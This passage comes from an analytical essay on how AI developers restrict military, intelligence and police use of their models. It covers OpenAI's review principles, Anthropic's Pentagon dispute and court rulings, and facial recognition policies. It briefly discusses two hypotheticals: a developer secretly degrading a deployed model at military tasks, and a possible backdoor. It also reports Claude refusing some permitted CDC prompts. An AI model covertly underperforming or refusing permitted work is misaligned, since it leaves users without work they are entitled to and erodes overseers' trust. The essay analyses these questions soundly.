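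An air force might send a drone to destroy naval radars. An officer chooses the type of radar, the area of sea and a two-hour limit, and the drone then attacks whatever matches without anyone approving the individual strike. OpenAI could allow this, since the officer made those choices. But if the officer doesn't know that the software often mistakes a fishing boat's radar for a warship's, the decision was not an informed one, and the same mission should fail the test. To tell whether the decision was informed, OpenAI would have to ask the air force about testing and training.

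The phrase "appropriate human judgment" is also very close to the wording of existing Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons. Shoker notes that this policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgement", and that experts disagree about what that means in practice. On this point, then, OpenAI adds little to the Pentagon's own requirements. The main addition is a second reviewer, who can disagree with the military about what is appropriate.

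OpenAI's usage policy bans "weapons development, procurement, or use", which appears to cover software that helps select missile targets. The ban is compatible with approvals for targeting because OpenAI can grant named partners exceptions to "certain restrictions" in the policy. OpenAI does not list those restrictions, but an approval for targeting would presumably need an exception to the weapons ban.

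OpenAI compares its process to the common law. It expects to document how it applies the principles to each request, and the decisions should form a body of "case law" that defines vague terms more clearly. This is a reasonable way to clarify what "appropriate" means, because nobody can foresee every system an army will propose.

The comparison with courts is generous, though, because courts usually publish their decisions, hear both sides and allow appeals. OpenAI promises to share its precedents within the company, as far as law and security permit, and to communicate any resulting changes to the principles. An outsider could therefore read the principles without learning whether OpenAI had approved the radar drone. The people whom a system might harm take no part in the review, and OpenAI earns money if it decides to approve. Published summaries of the decisions, with sensitive details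 removed, would help, as would occasional dissenting opinions.

### The February red lines and the July wording

OpenAI stated three red lines when it announced its Pentagon contract in February 2026. In July it said that these red lines were consistent with the new principles, but the wording of each had changed.

| Subject | Red line, February 2026 | Principles, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No "mass domestic surveillance" | No "unauthorized or unconstrained" domestic collection, analysis or monitoring; no retaliation for the lawful exercise of rights |
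| Weapons | No use "to direct autonomous weapons systems" | No use of force "without appropriate human judgment and accountability" |
| Decisions about people | No "high-stakes automated decisions" | No system that makes or triggers such decisions without appropriate human judgement |

The change on weapons is the largest. In the radar example, software directs an autonomous weapon for two hours. Read literally, the February red line forbids that, while the July text may permit it. The two are consistent only if "direct" meant "direct without human limits". OpenAI quotes a contract clause that supports this reading, under which its system will not "independently direct" autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. If that is what "direct" meant, OpenAI promised more in its February slogan than it had agreed with its customer. Shoker said at the time that "direct"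 needed clarifying, and expected OpenAI to accept a role for its models inside autonomous weapons systems.

The July text is better on surveillance in some respects. It protects everyone within a government's jurisdiction, including a foreign student in Texas, whereas the language OpenAI added to its contract in March protects "U.S. persons and nationals". OpenAI also named abuses that the slogan had not, including fabricating evidence and using inferred traits to disadvantage people.

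The word "unauthorized" is a weakness because it might not cover legal monitoring. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* pointed this out about OpenAI's usage policy, which had earlier restricted "unauthorized monitoring of individuals". The same difficulty remains. If a legislature authorises the bulk analysis of citizens' phone records and sets some limits, the analysis is neither unauthorised nor unconstrained, but those citizens may still feel that their government is watching all of them.

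### Google, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Meta and Mistral

Google has no public rule for armies or intelligence services comparable to OpenAI's. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) does not mention the military. It forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent and generating content that facilitates violence, but Google may make exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms. In February, Google (2026) published an acceptable use policy for its cloud services, which it has since replaced. That policy did not mention military customers or weapons either. It prohibited promoting illegal activity, including terrorism and violence that can kill, but this prohibition would not normally cover a lawful order to a soldier.

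Google's specific limits on military use are in its contract with the Pentagon. The Next Web reported that the contract names two purposes outside the system's intended use, for which it "should not be used": mass surveillance at home, and autonomous weapons that lack proper human control. "Should not" is weaker than "shall not", which lawyers normally use for a duty. Google also has no right to veto lawful operational decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. A spokesperson defended the deal as access to commercial models on standard industry terms, which again relies on the distinction between selling a general product and building a military one.

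xAI's agreement with the Pentagon contains similar language, according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*, and Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms by May 2026. For these companies the main limit on the Pentagon's use is therefore American law, as the government interprets it. Amazon had also published a limit of its own. Its policy on responsible AI, as worded in 2025, forbade customers to use its AI services for a lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation or control.

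Microsoft and Amazon are also intermediaries. Clegg mentions that both host Llama for government customers on clouds built for sensitive data. Amazon also hosts Claude for the intelligence agencies. An agency that finds one model's terms too strict can often choose another model from the same cloud provider, which reduces the effect of any single developer's refusal.

Under Meta's exception for Llama, contractors run the model on their own machines, so nobody at Meta reviews or approves individual missions. The French developer Mistral agreed in February 2025 to work with Helsing, a German defence company, on models for military platforms. This custom work makes Mistral more like an ordinary defence supplier, whereas Google now treats such work with more caution than general access.

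### Foreign and domestic intelligence

Anthropic's first exceptions covered only foreign intelligence, and OpenAI and Google also single out domestic surveillance in their limits. The companies took this distinction between foreign and domestic surveillance from US law. The Fourth Amendment protects people in the United States, and US citizens elsewhere, against unreasonable searches, but it generally doesn't protect foreigners abroad. Separate rules govern spying at home and overseas, and agencies must state a foreign intelligence purpose for much of what they collect.

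The main argument for treating domestic and foreign surveillance differently is that a government has more power over its own residents. It can arrest, tax and prosecute them, which a foreign agency can rarely do, and it has a motive to watch its opponents before an election. OpenAI argues that mass domestic surveillance undermines the relationship between a government and its people on which democratic accountability depends. Anthropic likewise supports lawful foreign intelligence but considers mass domestic surveillance a danger to democratic freedoms, according to AI Spectrum India's *Anthropic Reaffirms US Defence Commitment After Cutting Off China-Linked Access*. Companies also have a practical reason to make the distinction, since one that refused all surveillance would have very little to sell to an intelligence service.

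Foreigners have reason to find this unsatisfying, since the agency that reads their messages may pass what it learns to forces that could launch a missile at them. The argument from power shows that domestic surveillance is a special danger to democracy, but not that foreign surveillance is harmless. A company that relies on the distinction between the two still needs some limit on what its customers do to people abroad.

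The division also assumes that foreign and domestic data are separate, but they can overlap. Suppose an American nurse in Nairobi writes regularly to her brother in Ohio. A US intelligence agency looking for arms smugglers copies traffic from a Kenyan telephone company, including her messages. The agency collected the messages abroad, for a foreign purpose, but they are the private correspondence of two American citizens.

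First the agency has a model search the whole collection for signs of smuggling. None of the published wordings clearly forbids this. Anthropic's 2024 exceptions would cover the search if it is legally authorised. OpenAI's March contract language does not extend to the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, but it can still serve as a test. It forbids "deliberate" monitoring of Americans, and here nobody has set out to monitor any, although the model reads every letter.

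Suppose an analyst learns that a nurse once rented a room from a smuggler, and asks the model for everything the nurse has written. This is deliberate monitoring, which OpenAI's contract language forbids regardless of where the data came from. Whether Anthropic's exceptions allow it depends on whether the law treats the request as foreign intelligence analysis, which it might. A rule against "mass" surveillance would not cover a request about one person.

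Finally, the agency asks the model to go through the letters of every American in the collection and list the people who criticise the government. This is the case the companies say they want to prevent. OpenAI's July principles should exclude it if the agency uses the list to retaliate. If the agency only keeps the list, whether the principles exclude it depends on whether someone authorised it and whether analysing foreign-collected data counts as "domestic" use. The brother is within American jurisdiction, but the nurse is not, so she is protected only if the government's "own population" includes citizens who live abroad.

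Agencies have long picked up citizens' messages while spying on foreigners, and language models make this problem more serious. Agencies never had enough analysts to read all the messages, and that shortage protected people about as well as some of the rules did. Now a model can read them all, and the intrusion comes mainly when the agency searches the data. A rule about where the agency collected the data therefore applies too early. I think OpenAI's March wording, which depends on whom the agency is deliberately watching, is the best of the published versions, though it would be stronger if it also covered bulk searches that include Americans without naming any.

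Allied governments could get round OpenAI's definition of domestic mass surveillance, which covers a government's surveillance of its own population or of other people within its jurisdiction. If a British agency analysed the letters of a million Americans, it would be watching foreigners outside its jurisdiction, and it could then send its findings to Washington. OpenAI could still refuse on the ground that the arrangement evades American law, but only if it knew about the exchange, and agencies keep such exchanges secret.

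## The dispute over "all lawful uses"

An "all lawful uses" clause is a contract term that lets a government customer use a model for anything the law permits. It replaces the developer's usage policy for that customer, so an agency no longer has to negotiate an exception for a use the policy forbids. The agency only has to satisfy its own lawyers that the use is legal. The clause doesn't change the model, which may still refuse a request because of how the developer trained it.

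In January 2026 the Pentagon made the "all lawful uses" clause a condition for every company that sells it AI. Anthropic refused to sign, the government retaliated, and Anthropic challenged the retaliation in two courts, which reached opposite results. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) is the fullest public account of the dispute. Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for Anthropic, and the government did not contest most of the facts in the order.

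### From negotiation to ultimatum

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under tailored government terms. By January 2026 those terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. In 2024 Anthropic had said that its ban on malicious cyber operations still applied to government agencies, so either the terms had loosened or Anthropic did not count a state's own operations as malicious. The bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on "lethal autonomous warfare" stayed in place throughout.

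In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and to allow the department, its contractors and their subcontractors all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language by email.

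On weapons, Amodei objected that Claude was not yet reliable enough. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Only legislation could fully resolve his surveillance objection.

On 3 January US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic reportedly raised concerns about Claude's role in the operation with Palantir, the contractor through which the military used it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon had misunderstood, and Amodei told officials before the government acted that the company did not object to the use. Lin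 found no evidence that Anthropic tried to stop anything, and the record does not show whether its executive was asking about Claude's competence, the legality of the raid or something else. Still, an officer planning a secret operation could reasonably dislike a supplier that had asked questions about an earlier one.

Six days after the raid, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" language in all its contracts for AI services. The Pentagon now had a general rule against restrictions like Anthropic's two bans, so the company could no longer keep them as an exception that suited both sides.

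Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon's many other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding meant for suppliers that endanger military systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

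Lin thought these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other as essential. They are not quite contradictory, since a buyer can worry about a supplier because it depends on the product. But compulsion only makes sense against a supplier that refuses openly, because a government that feared secret sabotage would hardly force the supplier to keep delivering.

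On 26 February Amodei said publicly that Anthropic could not in good conscience provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

### The designations

President Trump responded on social media the next afternoon. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do business with Anthropic. Read literally, his statement barred even a company that cleaned barracks from using Claude for its invoices.

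The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memo dated 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 per cent and cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

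### What OpenAI and the other suppliers signed

Within hours of Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced an agreement in which it accepted the clause that Anthropic had refused. But it also announced three red lines, on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

OpenAI could promise both because the contract limits autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon could not loosen this limit by rewriting its policy. OpenAI therefore gained mainly the right to end the contract if the Pentagon breached it by breaking its own rules on autonomous weapons.

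In March, after protests from staff and customers, OpenAI added a ban to its Pentagon deal on deliberately monitoring Americans, including with personal data that the government buys from commercial sellers. If the ban applies even when buying the data would be lawful, the Pentagon gave OpenAI part of what it had refused Anthropic a week earlier. Amodei called the original deal's "safety layer" "safety theater" in an internal message that leaked to the press.

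Google and xAI accepted the weaker "should not be used" wording on the two subjects that Anthropic's bans cover. Less is known about what Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had signed by May.

| Supplier | Autonomous weapons | Domestic surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms the Pentagon rejected) | Forbidden even where lawful | Mass surveillance of Americans forbidden even where lawful |
| OpenAI | Forbidden where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Deliberate monitoring of Americans forbidden since March |
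| Google | "Should not", without proper human control | Mass surveillance "should not" happen |

All three companies can therefore say they oppose the same abuses, but they differ on whether their limits still apply when the government's lawyers have approved a use.

### Two statutes

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

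Congress enacted the older law, section 3252 of the military's legal code, because it feared that a globalised computer industry would let attackers reach American defence systems through their components. The law lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or commanding forces, if an "adversary" might sabotage the system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. The Secretary must first determine in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must tell congressional committees which alternatives he considered. He cannot use the law to exclude a supplier from civilian agencies, or to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the supplier.

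The newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that an excluded company has 60 days to seek review in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. No other court can review the exclusion.

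### The California ruling

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled on the merits on 27 August. By then the government had dropped much of its original case. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, possibly through a hidden backdoor. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that once the Pentagon has deployed a model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what soldiers type into it. It can only offer a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

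Lin held that this did not meet the definition in section 3252, because Congress had covert attacks in mind and Anthropic had insisted on its contract terms openly. Being stubborn or asking awkward questions does not make a supplier a potential adversary. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He asserted that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that he had considered one, and his letters to Congress left out the required discussion. The government conceded that no statute authorised his ban on all business with Anthropic.

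Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment, which forbids officials to punish people for protected speech. A company that claims retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's action would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. If the company shows all this, the government must prove that it would have taken the same action regardless of the speech.

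The best evidence of motive came from Michael, who wrote that Anthropic's "risk level escalated" during the talks, partly because the company used the talks for publicity and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top secret facility clearance and praised its work during the two years the two bans had been in force, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

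She also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. But she did not order the Pentagon to buy anything, and both sides agreed that it could choose another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the beginning. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a fairly limited financial loss for one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche calling the order "a resounding victory for military readiness". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical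 Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it a black box.

On 25 September Katsas and Rao upheld the designation, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority held that a person manipulates a product by shaping its design or operation to deny the user some function, and that Anthropic does this whenever it trains Claude. They did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why".

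On this reading, Anthropic's lack of a remote off switch hardly matters. The Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", so it will need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic will train every one of them. On the same reading, Hegseth could cut ties with Anthropic completely without first examining each main contractor's possible uses of Claude to find a milder measure.

The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy about AI safety is protected speech but found that this advocacy had not caused the exclusion. It concluded that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. The majority also held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic responded to a later notice and Hegseth refused in June to reconsider.

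Henderson read "manipulate" in light of the words around it. Congress listed it with sabotage and maliciously introducing an unwanted function, which suggests deliberate and deceptive subversion. She did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

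The text gives the majority some support, since Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had earlier written "adversary". But changing who can pose the risk does not settle what conduct creates it, and the majority's reading of "manipulate" has no obvious limit. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so OpenAI and Google also manipulate their models in this sense. They are protected because the Secretary is satisfied with their contracts. Henderson's reading also has a drawback. If a supplier openly announced that its next model would refuse orders in wartime, the Pentagon could stop buying from it but could not use this law to remove its software from contractors' products. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules appeared able to deal with subcontractors.

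The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, so the two rulings are compatible on the statutes but conflict on speech. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority, because he threatened Anthropic with the designation if it refused the clause, but did not ask it to stop talking. Michael's memo supports Lin. The government also undercut its own position by telling Lin that it feared secret changes to Claude regardless of its contractual rights, which implies that Anthropic could not have removed the danger by signing. No other supplier refused the clause quietly, so there is no case to show what would have happened to one that did.

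### Rehearing and appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The court does not seem to have decided by early December. On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

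The government appealed Lin's temporary March order in California, and both sides asked the appeals court there to wait for the D.C. Circuit to rule. News coverage does not seem to have reported an appeal against her August judgment. The designation under section 3252 is gone, but for now the designation under the 2018 law still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

A court victory would clear Anthropic's name and let it work with contractors again, but it would not restore the Pentagon as a customer. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reports that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work off Anthropic and expected to finish that month.

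### Who should decide lawful military uses

Behind the legal dispute is an argument about democracy. Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. Hegseth accused "unelected tech executives" of trying to seize a veto over operations. Stated more carefully, the argument has four premises:

1. Someone has to decide which lawful operations the armed forces carry out, and with what tools.
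2. In a democracy that authority belongs to elected leaders and their appointees, under laws that a legislature passes and courts enforce.
3. A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes part of that authority for itself.
4. Voters did not choose the supplier and cannot remove it.

It follows that suppliers should not forbid lawful military uses.

Amodei accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and few people would dispute that voters cannot dismiss him. People disagree about whether a supplier that forbids a use takes over a public decision, and whether a lawful use is one the public has approved.

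The law is a poor guide to what surveillance the public has approved. Suppose an agency lawfully buys the location records of every phone in a city and asks a model to list who attends which mosque, union meeting or fertility clinic. Congress never voted to allow such a list. It is lawful because nobody with the power to forbid it foresaw that software could compile it.

An "all lawful uses" agreement is a problem for weapons because the customer writes some of the rules. The Pentagon's own policy requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and the department can revise that policy without asking Congress. A supplier that agrees to all lawful uses is therefore partly agreeing to whatever the Pentagon decides to allow itself.

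Defenders of the clause can answer that Congress should fill these gaps, and that a chief executive has no better claim to do so than a general. That is a good answer to any company that wants to make policy for the whole country. If another supplier with other convictions refused to support nuclear deterrence or the defence of an unpopular ally, people who cheered Anthropic would probably see the problem.

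But Anthropic's bans covered only its own product, so they did not give it command of the military. Congress could still legislate, and the Pentagon could still analyse the phone records with another company's model. Even Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, in his statement on the California ruling, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). Thayer filed the only outside brief that the docket lists in support of the government.

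The case for letting a company decline a sale would be weaker if every capable supplier declined the same one. Together they would then be deciding what the armed forces could do, and the premise about taking public authority would be true of them as a group. The Pentagon was never in that position, because six other companies were willing to sign. If it ever is, it could use the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed to compel supply. Hegseth threatened to use the act, then chose a designation that also penalized Anthropic's dealings with others.

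### Limits on a product already in service

Thayer objects mainly to a supplier selling a mission-critical product and then keeping control over its lawful uses. This is the government's strongest argument, and the comparison with the shipyard does not address it. An army can plan around a product it cannot buy, but once it relies on a product, it can find out about a limit when it most needs to use it.

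Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the bans. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Even so, an exception granted by phone could come too late. Suppose fifty drones attack a frigate, and the crew can stop them only by letting software choose the targets and fire. The crew would have no time to call Anthropic. Both sides might agree that the ban was never meant for such a case, but the crew would need to know that before the attack.

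The limits were also hard for military users to apply. Many of them used Claude through contractors' software, and an analyst sorting intercepted messages may not know when the work becomes mass surveillance, so a cautious one will stop too early. The majority in Washington had this in mind when it said that Hegseth need not examine every use by every contractor.

Software can fail its users without anyone intending it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix the problem, and nobody accused the company of bad faith. A military unit under fire, unlike an epidemiologist, cannot wait for a fix.

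Future versions of a model also pose a risk to the Pentagon. It can test a new version before accepting it, but it can't test every situation, and a developer that disapproves of some military work could make the model slightly worse at it without leaving a trace. If the Pentagon refuses the update, it keeps an old model while its enemies' models improve. The government produced no evidence that Anthropic had degraded a model this way or planned to. Military planners still have to consider what a supplier could do, but the same caution would apply to OpenAI and Google.

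These worries justify using several suppliers, writing exceptions for emergencies in advance, testing every version and forbidding sudden withdrawal. They are weaker reasons for an "all lawful uses" clause, because a company that signs the clause still trains the next model. The government also told Lin that its fear of hidden changes did not depend on what the contract allowed.

Anthropic's two bans applied from the start, and the Pentagon worked under them for about two years before it asked for different terms. Commanders can plan around a limit they accepted in advance, as they do around the range of a missile. They can't do this when a supplier adds limits during an operation or leaves without a transition. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier if the two sides could not agree. Only the questions to Palantir about the Maduro raid gave officials some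 reason to wonder whether Anthropic would try to impose limits beyond those in its contract.

Constantin reports that a presidential memo in June barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on unless the government approves first. That rule directly addresses the risk of a supplier interfering with a model in service, and it applies equally to companies that signed the clause. The Pentagon could have asked Anthropic for the same promise in February, leaving only the two banned uses to negotiate.

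## Police and immigration authorities

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large technology companies announced within four days of each other that they would stop or pause sales of facial recognition to American police. The software compares a face in a photograph or video with a database of known faces and returns the most likely matches. Researchers had already shown that commercial face analysis made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men, and a false match can put the wrong person in jail.

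### The 2020 decisions

IBM acted first, in 2020, when its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software and opposed its use for mass surveillance or racial profiling. IBM withdrew the product from all customers, although people usually remember the decision as a restriction on particular ones. Its commitment did not rule out custom systems. In 2023 British journalists reported that IBM had signed a contract worth about £55 million to build a biometrics platform for the Home Office, including face matching for police and immigration officials. IBM said the contract was consistent with its 2020 commitment.

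Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its image analysis service, hoping Congress would pass a law in that time. Congress did not, and in 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium until further notice. The rule depends on both the customer and the use. A supermarket could use Rekognition to compare its shoppers' faces, but a police department may not use it to compare faces in a criminal investigation. Police may still compare faces to find a missing person, and they may use the features that recognise objects or text.

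Amazon's announcement did not mention federal agencies, although the company had pitched Rekognition to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) in 2018. In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed in an inventory of its AI systems that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition to search lawfully acquired images and video for items such as weapons, explosives and nudity. Amazon denied that it had relaxed the moratorium and pointed out that Rekognition has many features that do not compare faces. That rebuts the accusation about this project but does not settle whether the FBI, which investigates crimes and makes arrests, counts as a "police department".

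Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company did not sell facial recognition to US police departments and would not do so until a national law grounded in human rights governed the technology. Of the three restrictions, this was the most purely customer-based, since it depended on who was buying and where, but it too left out federal agencies.

### Microsoft's rule for US police

In May 2024 Microsoft wrote a similar rule for its Azure OpenAI service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. Some of those models can interpret photographs, so a customer might try to identify people with them. Quartz reported that Microsoft had banned facial recognition "by or for" police departments in the United States. A second rule barred police anywhere in the world from using the service with mobile cameras, such as those on officers' uniforms, to identify people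 in uncontrolled settings in real time. According to Biometric Update, Microsoft had earlier turned down a Californian police department that wanted live facial recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras.

By July 2024, Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* referred to "a state or local police department", which leaves out the FBI and ICE. In November that wording hardly mattered, because Microsoft prohibited every user from identifying people by their faces and mentioned state and local police only as an example.

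Under the code that Microsoft issued in April 2025 for all its enterprise AI services, customers may now identify people by face if Microsoft has approved them for modified content filtering or abuse monitoring. State and local police in the United States remain barred, with no provision for approval. The FBI, a bank or London's Metropolitan Police could therefore apply to match a face in a stored photograph, but the Chicago police could not. None of them may track a person persistently or identify someone in real time without that person's valid consent.

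The best defence of this distinction is that no supplier can examine the training and oversight of each of the roughly 18,000 police agencies in the United States. Refusing them all takes less work and is harder for an agency to argue against. But a supplier could easily examine ICE, which can detain and deport people and so can do at least as much damage with a false match as a town police force.

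Although the same code restricts American police more than private firms in their use of facial recognition, it gives police more freedom to infer sensitive information about people. It generally forbids such inferences without the person's explicit consent, but allows them for lawful use by police or other officials if an independent judiciary supervises those officials. Microsoft wrote the code partly to align with new regulation such as the EU's AI Act.

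### Anthropic's list of forbidden decisions

Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten its rules on police use. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) lists five versions of the company's usage policy since September 2023. An early version banned "any law enforcement application" and made exceptions only for US forces, which could use Claude for office work and to search for missing persons. A Canadian force had no exception, so the rule restricted use by country as well as by purpose. In June 2024 Anthropic kept a ban on official law enforcement applications but extended the exceptions to forces in any country.

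Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced simpler wording because exceptions in the old text had made it hard to tell which uses were permitted. Anthropic said the new text did not change what it allowed.

The November 2026 policy allows police applications unless they fit a prohibition, whereas the 2024 policy forbade them unless they fitted an exception. For example, the 2024 policy did not let investigators use Claude to model how a fire spread through an empty warehouse, because that is an official law enforcement application and neither office work nor a search for a missing person. The current policy appears to allow it, provided Claude does not go on to suggest whom to charge.

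Under its current policy, Anthropic forbids customers to "make or suggest" decisions to investigate, charge, arrest, detain, prosecute or sentence anyone, or to grant or revoke parole. It permits many other sensitive recommendations if a qualified person reviews them, but it expressly excludes law enforcement decisions from this exception.

The ban on tracking people without their consent, which also limits intelligence agencies, explicitly includes "monitoring in law enforcement investigations". Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, notes that it also covers building tools for such tracking. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications and says they draw on misuse the company observed over the past year, including in surveillance.

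A detective with a warrant to search a suspect's phone would probably break this rule by asking Claude to work out whom the suspect had been meeting. The warrant makes the search lawful, but the suspect has not consented. The policy permits "legal research and analysis" by police and courts, which certainly covers a question about the case law on warrants. The phrase might also cover ordinary analysis of evidence if "legal" describes only the research, but Anthropic adds that the permitted work cannot serve a forbidden purpose.

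The 2024 policy had a useful provision that expressly let police analyse data to find missing persons, but the current policy does not mention them. A missing girl cannot consent to a search of her phone's location records, so the ban on tracking, read literally, applies to the officers looking for her. Anthropic presumably does not want that result. It could agree tailored government terms with the force, but adding a line to the public policy would be faster for a small department with no lawyers to spare.

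### OpenAI's approval rule

OpenAI has both loosened and tightened its rules for police since 2023. That year, its usage policy banned high-risk government decision-making, with law enforcement and migration as examples. The January 2024 version narrowed the ban to high-stakes automated decisions. The prior-approval rule did not cover law enforcement until November 2026.

OpenAI still includes some police uses among the things customers may "never" do. Customers may not build facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, identify people remotely in public spaces in real time, or predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on their traits or a profile. The third ban does not cover predictions that also use evidence about a particular offence. OpenAI might still grant a named partner an exception to these bans.

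OpenAI reviews uses outside the list before deciding whether to allow them. Its principles do not rule out all investigative uses. A model may inform an officer's decision about whom to arrest, but may not make that decision. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore disagree most about whether a model may advise police. If a detective with 40 possible suspects in a burglary asks a model which five to question first, Anthropic's public policy forbids the answer because it suggests whom to investigate. OpenAI could approve this use if the detective really makes the decision.

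For harmless work, however, OpenAI is stricter than Anthropic. A sergeant can ask Claude for a summary of recent rulings on vehicle searches, but might first need OpenAI's approval to ask ChatGPT, because legal research for a criminal case appears to be a law enforcement purpose.

| Request | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise rulings on vehicle searches | Allowed | Probably needs approval | Allowed |
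| Suggest which suspects to investigate | Forbidden, even with human review | Possible with approval and human judgement | Possible with human oversight, if based on facts linked to a crime |
| Identify passers-by on live street video | Forbidden | Forbidden, unless OpenAI grants an exception | Forbidden without consent |
| Recommend whether to grant asylum | Allowed with human review, if the applicant is told | Needs human review | Needs human oversight |

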